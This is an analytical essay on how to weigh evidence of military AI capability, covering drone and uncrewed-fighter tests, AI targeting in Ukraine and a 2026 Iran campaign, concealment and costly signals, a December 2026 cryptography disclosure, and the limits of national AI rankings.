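The United States showed a large swarm years earlier. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one user controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in a November 2021 experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DroneXL (2026) is right that the Chinese swarm was larger than any the United States had shown publicly, but a difference of about 70 drones matters less than what happened after the American experiment. In January 2026, more than four years later, Defense One (2026) reported that Ukrainian units still used one operator for each drone. The Pentagon had just opened a competition for software to solve this problem. In November it announced progress on that software, which Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026)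 describes as letting one person direct air, sea and land vehicles of different makes. So far, the number of drones one person can control in a demonstration has been a poor predictor of what ordinary units can do.

American tests of uncrewed fighters are better documented, but they involve less autonomy than their publicity suggests. In July, Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target was digital. According to Anduril's account in Breaking Defense (2026), the aircraft took off, its software received the target's track, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stresses that only a human operator may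 decide to release a weapon.

The shot showed that the data link, the command sequence and the missile release worked. It did not test whether the aircraft could find an enemy or whether the missile would have hit one. General Atomics' YFQ-42A repeated the test in November from an internal weapons bay. An internal bay helps a stealthy aircraft stay hidden but is unrelated to AI. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, notes similar firings by Turkey and Australia. The Turkish drone shot down a real aerial target, which is stronger evidence that the whole weapon works.

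Two other flights provide better evidence of autonomy. In October, an F-22 pilot gave one YFQ-44A general instructions instead of steering it (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In November, Shield AI's software flew several of the drones in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The natural next test would be against an enemy that behaves unexpectedly.

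Such a test may be beginning. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December, in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, that two aircraft of each type had flown to Florida for Emerald Flag, where they will join crewed fighters in a practice offensive. The drones covered about 1,785 miles and cannot refuel in the air, so they could probably fly from Guam to Taiwan, but not back. An officer in the unit preparing them expects their part in the exercise to "be small" and wants to learn basic things, such as whether the radio works.

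The Air Force plans to release only "limited details" afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June, before either had fired a missile, and aims to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. An analyst should therefore treat the order as evidence of the Air Force's confidence rather than of the aircraft's performance.

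### Small drones and jamming

The Pentagon's Gauntlet competitions for small attack drones are good examples of instrumented tests with military operators. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, the first competition used about 100 troops with two hours' training. They had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 km away, and each team used ten drones. The results understate how well the drones would perform with expert operators and overstate how well they would perform against moving targets.

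Officials reported great progress in the second Gauntlet, which involved 1,858 flights by 23 models. All 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24 per cent of drones had reached 10 km in the first Gauntlet, according to Harper. These figures may not measure the same thing. If only one drone in ten of each model reached 15 km, officials could still truthfully say that all 11 models had done so. The share of flights that reached their target in each round would allow a fair comparison.

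DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the second Gauntlet would add jamming and the loss of satellite navigation. But a good result under jamming would not necessarily be due to AI. Skycutter's drone did well in the first Gauntlet, and Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) notes that its pilot can control it through a jam-proof fibre-optic cable.

A four-day American trial in Alaska was closer to a test of autonomy, because officials wanted to see whether long-range drones could find and hit targets when their navigation and communications were disrupted. The results were sobering, and ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* quotes an official as saying "we are just really far behind".

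### Ten successes in ten trials

If a company sends ten drones at a target and all ten hit it, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent. At that rate, the chance of ten hits in a row is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make it even smaller. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

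| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

This calculation assumes that the trials were independent and took place in conditions like those in war. Ten flights on one clear afternoon may all succeed for the same reason. A swarm of 200 drones is close to a single trial of its control software, because one fault could stop them all. The calculation also assumes that nobody left out failures. A drone that works half the time will succeed in about ten of 20 flights, and a video could show only those ten.

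The model warning list triggers its alarm for performance against jamming and decoys after success in three consecutive exercises or three months of combat. Three exercises are too few if each counts as one trial. Together they should include at least 59 separate attempts, on different days and against different forms of jamming.

### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can recognize 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing radio contact or satellite navigation, according to Vision of Humanity. The number of categories doesn't measure how often the software identifies equipment correctly. Russia's V2U drone chooses its own targets, but there is no reliable public count of how often it picks a real tank over a decoy or a tractor.

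Combat video rarely shows how many weapons were launched, because units mostly publish their hits. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 strikes by Russia's Lancet drone up to mid-2024. If all of them were hits, Russia's claimed hit rate of 77.7 per cent would imply about 3,600 launches. If Russia had launched 7,000, the rate would be 40 per cent.

A strike may also succeed because of another part of the system. In January 2026 a Lancet destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun after reconnaissance drones had sent the target's coordinates. Even if the Lancet steered itself at the end, the reconnaissance crew had done the harder job of finding the gun.

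Ukraine's AI-guided Bumblebee has made thousands of combat flights, which show better than any demonstration that soldiers can use such a drone repeatedly. However, the total measures attempts rather than hits. To measure what the AI adds, a unit could switch the guidance software on for randomly chosen flights of the same drone. If 90 of 200 attacks succeeded with it and 50 of 200 without it, the estimated gain would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of about 11 to 29. Without random selection, pilots would reserve the software for certain targets or weather, and those differences would also affect the result.

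### The first 12 hours in Iran

US Central Command carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Vision of Humanity links this pace to the Maven targeting system and to a process that took seconds instead of hours or days. AI probably sped up target processing, but the strike count is weak evidence of how much it contributed.

Nine hundred strikes in half a day is a rate of 1,800 a day, compared with an average of about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days. The opening burst fits a campaign in which planners had chosen the targets and positioned aircraft and missiles in advance, rather than one in which Maven later became five times slower. AI may have helped prepare the target list, but if so, its speed during the first 12 hours mattered less. Large opening attacks also predate modern AI. In 1991, US-led forces flew more than 2,000 sorties in the first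 24 hours of their campaign against Iraq, although many of them did not drop bombs.

Air superiority and weak defences also made a difference. Aircraft that can fly over a country safely can look for targets, attack them and come back to check the results. The earlier American operation in Venezuela raised the same problem, because an attacker's new software would have looked impressive there whatever it contributed. Venezuela had Russian air defences and Chinese radars, but US forces seemingly made them useless. Morris and colleagues note that some analysts mainly blame poor integration, readiness and execution rather than the equipment.

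Faster targeting can also come from less checking. According to Vision of Humanity, Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each recommendation from the AI system Lavender before approving a strike in Gaza. A headquarters that checked targets chosen by human analysts just as briefly would also become much faster and make more mistakes.

Four figures would help isolate the effect of AI in Iran: how many targets US forces first found after the fighting began, how long they took from sighting to strike, how many strikes hit the wrong target or nothing useful, and how headquarters without Maven performed over the same days. Without these figures, an analyst can reasonably conclude that AI removed a bottleneck in processing targets, but not that it caused any particular share of the 900 strikes.

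### From smaller wars to a great-power war

Results from smaller wars apply best to tasks that an enemy can do little to disrupt, such as sorting large numbers of images, and less well to tasks that depend on aircraft surviving or on radio links. Suppose AI doubles the number of targets an air force finds each day from 100 to 200. The air force hits 90 more targets a day if 90 per cent of its strikes get through, but only 20 more if a stronger enemy lets 20 per cent through. The enemy could also attack the satellites and data links, so that the air force finds fewer than 200 targets.

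Ukraine is a better guide than Iran to fighting under jamming, because both armies there jam heavily and adapt to each other within weeks. But most of its drone combat is over land and at short range, while a war over Taiwan would involve ships, long flights over water and attacks on distant air bases. China lacks combat experience, and *China's AI Arsenal* notes that the PLA is short of the data needed to train military AI, such as the electronic signatures of enemy radars and weapons. American forces have fought far more recently, but not against an opponent as strong as China. Jones and colleagues expect every military, including the American one, to face serious difficulties in such a war.

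Combat is not always the best evidence. For a war over Taiwan, an exercise in the western Pacific with heavy jamming and an opponent free to attack bases and satellites could be more informative than thousands of strikes on a country that could barely defend its airspace. An analyst should first ask how closely the opponent and conditions resemble those of the war in question, and only then whether the evidence came from combat.

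## Detecting exaggeration, bluff and concealment

Governments and companies choose which test results and combat videos to release and which capabilities to keep secret. Their motives help predict whether the evidence makes a capability look stronger or weaker than it is.

| Who | Motive | Usual distortion | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Sales and investment | They overstate what their product can do | Trials that the buyer designs, repeat orders |
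| Armed services and officials | Larger budgets | They overstate the rival's strength | Counts by an agency with nothing to gain |
| States that want to deter | Making an attack look hopeless | They overstate their own strength | Unscripted tests, spending on upkeep |
| States that rely on surprise | Keeping the rival unprepared | They hide what they have | Odd purchases, missing experts, sudden defensive measures |

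An organization can have several motives at once. Before their planned share sales, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted investors to see fast-growing businesses and governments to see acceptable risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold was a safety warning, but it also advertised a powerful product. OpenAI's decision to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first is better evidence than the "critical" label, because it probably reduced sales.

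### When states reveal a secret weapon

A secret weapon may help to win a war but cannot deter one, because the rival doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent an attack because Soviet leaders have not yet announced it. But revealing a weapon lets the rival start work on a countermeasure.

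*Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, proposes that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when the capability can be duplicated, so that losing it would matter less, and when it is unclear whether the rival could counter it. In the 1980s, for example, the US Navy said publicly that it would hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war. The Soviet Union could not quickly make its existing submarines quieter, and the Navy did not explain how it tracked them.

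States can also keep a weapon secret because they fear rivals will copy it. During the Second World War, Britain developed Window, strips of foil that filled radar screens with false echoes. It held them back for more than a year, until July 1943, because Germany might use the same trick against British radar. Germany had already developed its own version and was hiding it for the same reason. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the risk that a revealed technology will spread.

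AI capabilities differ greatly in how much value they lose when a rival learns about them. A cyber weapon may depend on a flaw that the rival can repair within days, so its owner has good reason to hide it. A new training method is also worth hiding, because other developers can learn what to try from even a vague announcement that it works. Mass production of drones is safer to reveal, since a rival may need years to build enough defences. Public evidence will therefore over-represent drones and under-represent cyber weapons, regardless of which matters more.

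A state may also reveal something in order to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures that provoke a rival into spending on defences against a capability it only partly understands. A parade of AI-guided drones could have this purpose even if the drones were real.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States twice overestimated Soviet forces during the 1950s, by a wide margin.

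| Soviet weapon | High American estimate | True number | What corrected the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers in 1960 | About 800 | Fewer than 200 | Flights by U-2 spy planes from 1956 |
| Intercontinental missiles in 1961 | 500 | About 4 ready to launch | Corona satellite photographs from 1960 |

The supposed bomber gap owed much to an air show near Moscow in July 1955. Ten new bombers reportedly flew past, turned out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American analysts then projected how many the Soviet factories could build in the following years. The US Air Force wanted more bombers of its own, and in 1956 Congress gave it about $900 million more than the administration had requested.

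Soviet boasting and American budget politics both encouraged high estimates of the Soviet missile force. To deter the United States, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In June 1961 the main American intelligence estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, put the number at about 120. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought there were only a few.

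The Army and Navy had a motive to give a low number, and they were right. An analyst should therefore use motive to decide which claims to check most closely, not which are true. Both gaps also came from confusing factories' capacity with their output, a mistake an analyst could still make with Chinese drones.

Alarm among officials about a rival's AI is weak evidence of a coming shift in the military balance. Mulligan (2026) notes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that the CIA was already concerned about Soviet advances in AI in 1964, but the Soviet Union gained no military advantage from AI.

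### Flerov and the missing papers

Concealment can leave evidence of its own. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. In early 1942 Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response. Papers on nuclear fission had almost disappeared from American and British journals, and the leading researchers had stopped publishing on it.

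Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet programme. He was right. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940, and the US government was by then organizing the Manhattan Project. The letter's influence on Stalin is less clear, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about the bomb.

Flerov's inference was strong because fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and nobody was yet selling products based on it, so commercial secrecy was an unlikely reason for the silence. War work on radar could explain why some physicists had stopped publishing, but it could not so easily explain why nearly a whole subject had vanished. Suppose an analyst in 1942 saw a 20 per cent chance of a secret project and judged this silence nine times as likely if the project existed as if it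 did not. The odds would rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69 per cent.

Silence from AI companies is much weaker evidence of a secret military project, because they stop publishing to protect their profits. If silence were only 1.2 times as likely with such a project as without one, the same initial 20 per cent probability of a project would rise to just 23 per cent.

A halt in publishing by AI researchers would be stronger evidence of concealment if it resembled the one Flerov noticed. Undersea sensing, which is already on the model warning list, is a good subject to watch because it has little commercial value. The evidence would be strongest if authors at several institutions stopped publishing within a few months of each other.

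### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or action that would hurt a sender who did not mean it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes four ways a signal can be costly, and CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applies them to AI. The examples below are illustrative.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens later | A state builds a test range where foreign observers can watch its drones |
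| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises that people will control every nuclear launch |
| Instalment costs | Regularly, for years | A state commits itself to funding a permanent inspection office |
| Reducible costs | At once, but good conduct recovers some of the money | A company buys expensive monitoring equipment and gains customers who value it |

A promise constrains a leader only if others can detect a breach. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Satellites can detect missile silos but not the software that advises a commander, so either country could weaken its commitment without the other noticing. CSET also warns that signals can confuse some audiences and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

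*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that armed forces can adapt a general AI model that a company built for civilians, so even a complete and honest description of the model may not show what a state intends to do with it.

Software is hard to verify because it looks the same whether it works or not. Two drones can have identical cameras and processors even if only one can reliably tell a tank from a tractor. An inspector could test both, but their owner could install different software afterward. A hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, would show whether a particular file had changed, but not which file the drone would use in a war. Someone who works with the system might know, which is one reason to keep recruiting human sources.

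AI also makes some evidence easier to fake. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection were beating efforts to see everything on the battlefield. A convincing film or a stream of false radio messages is easy to generate, but a brigade's fuel use over a year of training is much harder to fake.

Codebreaking is partly an exception. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack on a code is very easy to verify if it runs in a few hours, because anyone can check that it recovers the keys. A sceptic could also choose an encrypted message and ask the claimant to read it, who could do so without revealing the method. Improvements that only make an attack faster are much harder to check, and experts may need to examine the mathematics.

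### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The companies have been more open when less was at stake. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put few people at risk.

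Rumours began about two weeks before the first publication. Some were false, including claims that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early rumour came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, so many of the rumours may have had one source. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the RSA claim, which showed that the agency took it seriously but did not show that it was true.

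On 30 November Anthropic released four papers, one of which described how a future quantum computer could attack two of the newest encryption standards. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that the attack posed no immediate danger. Three days before the release, Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, had distinguished between two things: a coming breakthrough that would cause no imminent danger, about which Aaronson had specific information, and rumours of other, more dangerous discoveries. The papers accounted for the breakthrough but not the rumours, though an analyst might reasonably have taken them to explain both.

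On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The warning came three days before the companies' announcement. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked it to Anthropic's papers and noted that new purchases for these networks would have to meet the post-quantum standards from 1 January.

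Neither the deadline nor Anthropic's papers explain the December release well. The deadline could explain a reminder, but not why the NSA added "recent discoveries" by AI companies to the threat from quantum computers it had cited in an earlier release at the end of September (NSA, 2026). Anthropic's papers had weakened the mathematics behind the newer standards, so a government worried mainly about those papers would be unlikely to tell its most sensitive networks to adopt those standards faster. The advice to do so pointed to a problem with the older algorithms. An analyst could have inferred this even if the NSA had given no reason.

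A defender who protects itself against a secret threat often reveals part of the secret. On 3 December the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain said that the threat was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The centre would not identify the algorithms. But the newer standards replace today's public-key algorithms, which let strangers exchange keys and sign messages, so a foreign intelligence service would probably look for the weakness in those algorithms.

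People trying to protect a secret can also leak it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on Anthropic's quantum paper, posted a hash of its title so he could later prove he had known it. Another user had AI models generate plausible titles until one matched the hash. This method worked because a title is short enough to guess, and it would fail against a hash of a large model file.

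The companies had a motive to exaggerate, since a dangerous discovery makes their models look powerful. However, they are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, which will be expensive. The NSA also risked losing access to the foreign communications it spies on, since its targets could upgrade. These sacrifices and the British confirmation are good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but poorer evidence of how serious they are. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, which suggests that its experts do not expect an imminent collapse.

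Green and Long's conditions do not quite fit this case, because American networks share the weakness. Keeping the weakness secret might have helped the NSA read Chinese messages, but it would have left American messages exposed if China found it too. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer might also find one. The US government and the companies reached a compromise in which they revealed that the problem existed but kept the method secret.

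The announcement does not by itself show a shift in the military balance. Each side may have recorded encrypted messages that it can read later, and the side that replaces its old cryptography first will be better protected. The best indicator to watch is the replacement of equipment that cannot accept new algorithms, because this is expensive and hard to hide. If China had suddenly started replacing such equipment in October, that would have been a strong hint of its own discovery. After the public warnings, the same purchases would be much weaker evidence, because every government now has a reason to make them.

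### Checking a suspicious claim

Suppose a state broadcaster announces that the country's navy can use AI to track enemy submarines across the North Pacific. An analyst could check the claim in four steps.

1. Identify who gains if people believe it. The state might deter its rival, the navy could ask for more money, and the software's maker would attract customers. All three would benefit even if the system did not work, so the broadcast alone deserves little weight.
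2. Seek evidence that would be costly to fake. A film of dots moving across a screen belongs near the bottom of the ladder of evidence for demonstrations. Ships that spend months laying sensors are better evidence. So is a decision by the rival navy, which has no wish to help the bluff, to keep its submarines in port.
3. List the traces that a working system should leave, and look for the missing ones. These include seabed surveys, data cables, computing sites on shore, repair contracts and trained operators. Their absence counts only if the analyst could have seen them. Somebody may have disguised the purchases, as smugglers do with chips, or analysts may have overlooked plain evidence, as many did with DeepSeek.
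4. Keep a rival explanation alive until evidence rules it out. The navy might have an ordinary sonar network that works in one strait, or it might want its rival to waste billions on quieter submarines. Following one submarine through a strait would fit either explanation. Following several across the open ocean, on dates that the navy did not choose, would be hard to explain unless the system worked.

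## Testing national AI rankings as measures of military power

After checking each claim, an analyst still has separate findings about compute, factories, units and tests. A composite index can combine them into a single score by weighting and adding several measures. Several organizations publish such indices of national strength in AI, and newspapers often report them as the score in a race between the United States and China. The publishers did not design them to measure military power, so an analyst has to work out what the scores can show about a war.

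### How a composite index is made

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares countries' AI activity, development and impact. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain how they built the 2024 edition:

1. They chose 42 measures for 36 countries and sorted them into eight groups, or pillars, such as research, the economy and public opinion.
2. They filled gaps with the median for all countries. Russia had figures for only 55 per cent of the measures in 2023, so part of its score describes a typical country instead of Russia.
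3. They rescaled each measure so that the lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 100. A country's score is 100 × (its value − the lowest value) / (the highest value − the lowest value).
4. Four senior team members each assigned weights from 0 to 10, and the team used the medians. Research received 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6 and diversity 1. Education received only 2, partly because the data covered some countries poorly.
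5. They took a weighted average of the measures in each pillar, and then of the pillars.

The choice of scale alone can make a rival look close or far behind. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country had $1 million, China would score 12 out of 100 on Stanford's scale. NIPFP, an Indian public finance institute, uses a logarithmic scale for investment in its own index, and on that scale China would score 81. Stanford's method also fixes the leader at 100, so if American investment doubled, the American score would stay the same and China's would fall to 6.

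Even an index with equal weights depends on judgment about how to group its measures. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes the 2024 edition of Oxford Insights' readiness index, which averaged measures into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and pillars into a total. A national AI strategy was the only measure in one of its pillar's four dimensions, so it made up 1/12 of the total. That was almost four times the weight of supercomputers, which made up 1/45 because they were one of five measures in one of another pillar's three dimensions.

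### The current rankings

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) introduced the latest Stanford edition, which extends the data through 2024. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that this edition uses 23 measures, down from 42, and Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the scores. The next update is due by the end of this year, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2026).

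The Global AI Index comes from the British news organizations Tortoise and The Observer. *Global AI Index 2025* (Comland, 2025) identifies the latest edition as the sixth, and Taiwan News lists the index's components. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports China's place in Oxford Insights' ranking of how ready governments are to use AI. AI is only one of five technologies covered by the Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in June 2025.

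| Ranking | Components | Weights | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 | Research, talent, economy, infrastructure, policy, responsible AI, public opinion | Experts' choice, which users can change | 1st, 78.60 | 2nd, 36.95 |
| Global AI Index, 2025 | 108 measures of talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, commerce, government strategy | Publisher's choice | 1st | 2nd |
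| Oxford Insights, 2025 | 69 measures of policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, resilience | Equal in the 2024 edition | 1st | 6th, 75.55 |
| Belfer, 2025 | Semiconductors, AI, biotechnology, space, quantum technology | 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent | 1st, 84.3 | 2nd, 65.6 |

None of the four rankings has a main component for armed forces, and none of the 42 measures in Stanford's 2024 edition concerns weapons, soldiers, exercises or military spending. The Belfer index comes closest to measuring military power because it covers chips and satellites, which armies depend on heavily. But a country's strength in the space industry does not show how well its satellites would survive an attack.

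### How weights can reverse the order

Suppose two countries receive the following scores.

| Country | Compute | Production | Adoption | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 55 | 80 | 60 | 65 | 61 |

Country B ranks above country A if compute, production and adoption count equally. The order reverses when compute's weight passes about 42 per cent, with the rest split evenly between production and adoption. An analyst could defend a high weight for compute in a cyber campaign and a low one in a long war of drones and artillery. No single set of weights suits both, so a general ranking cannot show who would win a particular war.

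Adding the scores also lets strength in one measure make up for weakness in another. With weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, one extra point for compute offsets the loss of three points for production. If A's compute score rose to 100 while its production score fell to zero, its total would be 70, still well ahead of B. In a war, A could use its chips to design better drones but would have no factories to build them.

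Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give A a score of zero in that case. Taking each country's lowest score would put B ahead in the original example, by 55 to 40. The lowest score is a suitable measure when chips, factories and trained units are all necessary, but it is too strict when one can partly replace another. For example, better guidance can reduce the number of drones an army needs. An analyst has to decide how far such substitution is possible before choosing a formula.

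Publishers often defend their weights by showing that other methods produce almost the same ranking. NIPFP found correlations above 0.99 between its index and a version with statistically derived weights. That is good evidence that the ranking as a whole is stable, but almost no evidence about which country is first. In a ranking of 100 countries, swapping the top two lowers the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.99999.

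### Do the rankings measure the right thing?

Some results would be absurd as estimates of military power. In Stanford's 2024 edition, Luxembourg, which has roughly a thousand soldiers, scored 26.25 for economic competitiveness in AI, just behind China's 27.09. Luxembourg also came first in the per-capita ranking. Ukraine, which has more combat experience with AI-guided drones than almost any other country, is not among the 36 countries ranked.

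Stanford's measures are also a poor guide to the resources behind military AI. Median internet speed has a weight of 8, almost as much as supercomputing capacity's 10. The supercomputing figures come from the Top500 list, which omits most commercial AI data centres. Chinese operators have also largely stopped submitting their newest machines to the list. Four measures of investment make up 12 per cent of the total, but the tool does not count government AI budgets, as Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore misses some of the state money that supports Chinese developers.

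*《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) describes an index that the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China compiles with Peking University from 41 measures. The latest edition gives the United States 78.44 and China 60.49. Stanford also ranks the United States ahead of China. Because a Chinese state institute has little reason to favor the United States, this agreement is good evidence that the United States leads in AI generally.

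The two institutions disagree about whether China is catching up. The Chinese institute found that the American lead shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. In Stanford's ranking, the American lead grew from about 30 points for 2023 to about 42 in the next edition, but Stanford changed its measures between the two editions. If an analyst used either total to decide whether to raise an alarm, the decision would depend mainly on which institution's method they chose.

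Changing what a ranking measures can even reverse its order. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), which puts more emphasis on productive use of AI, ranks China first and the United States tenth. It includes industrial robots, which are more closely related to wartime production than research papers are. But robots per worker can also mislead. China has only 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with South Korea's 1,220, but its manufacturing industry is far larger.

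### What past wars show about power indices

Political scientists have argued about national scores for much longer. The best-known score is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the Correlates of War project developed in the 1960s and 1970s to study why wars happen. It averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. Military measures make up a third of the index, far more than in any of the AI rankings.

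The index has obvious problems as a guide to the modern military balance. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone adds about 9 of a possible 100 points to its score. The index has put China ahead of the United States since the mid-1990s, when the PLA could not have matched American forces in most kinds of war. It also put the Soviet Union ahead for much of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the country collapsed.

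In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that such indices count a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its people. A poor, populous country can have a large economy and army but little left over for fighting abroad. Beckley proposes multiplying gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person, so that the measure reflects both size and efficiency.

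Beckley tests this on four long rivalries in which the side with more total resources did badly: China against Britain, China against Japan, Russia against Germany, and the Soviet Union against the United States. Japan, for example, defeated a much larger China in 1894–95. Beckley chose these cases because measures of total and surplus resources gave different answers, so they are useful for comparing the two kinds of measure but don't show how often either is right. In a statistical comparison across two centuries of wars and disputes, Beckley's formula also predicted the winners better than GDP or the Correlates of War index.

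The formula's result still depends heavily on how economists compare prices. In round figures for 2025, American GDP was $30 trillion and Chinese GDP $19 trillion, and China had about 4.1 times as many people. With these figures, Beckley's formula puts the United States about ten times ahead. If Chinese GDP is adjusted for China's lower prices, to about $41 trillion, the American lead falls to little more than two to one. Neither ratio reflects the distance to Taiwan or the number of missiles within range of it.

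National totals also fail to predict the winner when one side cares more about the war or fights more effectively. The United States had far greater resources than North Vietnam by any of these measures, and Russia had far more than Ukraine in 2022. The AI rankings have an even weaker record, because the main ones are less than ten years old and no two great powers have fought each other in that time. A short run of correct predictions would prove little, because tossing a coin has a 17 per cent chance of picking the winner in at least seven wars out of ten.

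### A ranking based on judgment

In the *Index of U.S. Military Strength*, analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, grade each US armed service from "very weak" to "very strong" on the size of its forces, the quality and age of its equipment, and its readiness. They ask whether US forces could fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time. In the 2024 edition, they rated the forces "weak" overall.

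Heritage starts with a task that forces must perform, so its question is much closer to the military balance than anything in the AI rankings. Experts can also consider things that are hard to count, such as poor maintenance. But the grades depend on a standard that Heritage chooses, and Heritage has long argued for higher military spending. The Marine Corps rose from "marginal" to "strong" in the 2022 edition partly because Heritage had cut its requirement from 36 infantry battalions to 30. The grades also measure US forces against an American standard, so they could stay the same while China's forces improved. To use the method to warn of a shift in the balance, analysts would have to grade both sides against the same war and publish their reasons.

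### What a warning analyst can use

Defenders of AI rankings argue that the rankings draw attention to neglected weaknesses. Taiwan came 16th in the Global AI Index, ranking 7th for infrastructure but 33rd for talent. A Taiwanese industry official used the results to identify three barriers to reaching the top ten: a shortage of senior AI specialists, too few AI businesses and a weak capacity to create new technology. A government that watched only its chip industry might have missed them. This is a good use of an index because it compares the component scores instead of relying on the overall rank.

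Rankings can also help analysts compare countries over time, but only if the publisher recalculates earlier years with the same method. Otherwise a change in method can look like national progress. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel et al., 2023) placed China 16th, and Oxford Insights placed it sixth two years later. By then, Oxford Insights had replaced the index's three pillars with six and used 69 measures instead of about 40. China's government may have improved, but the change in rank doesn't show by how much.

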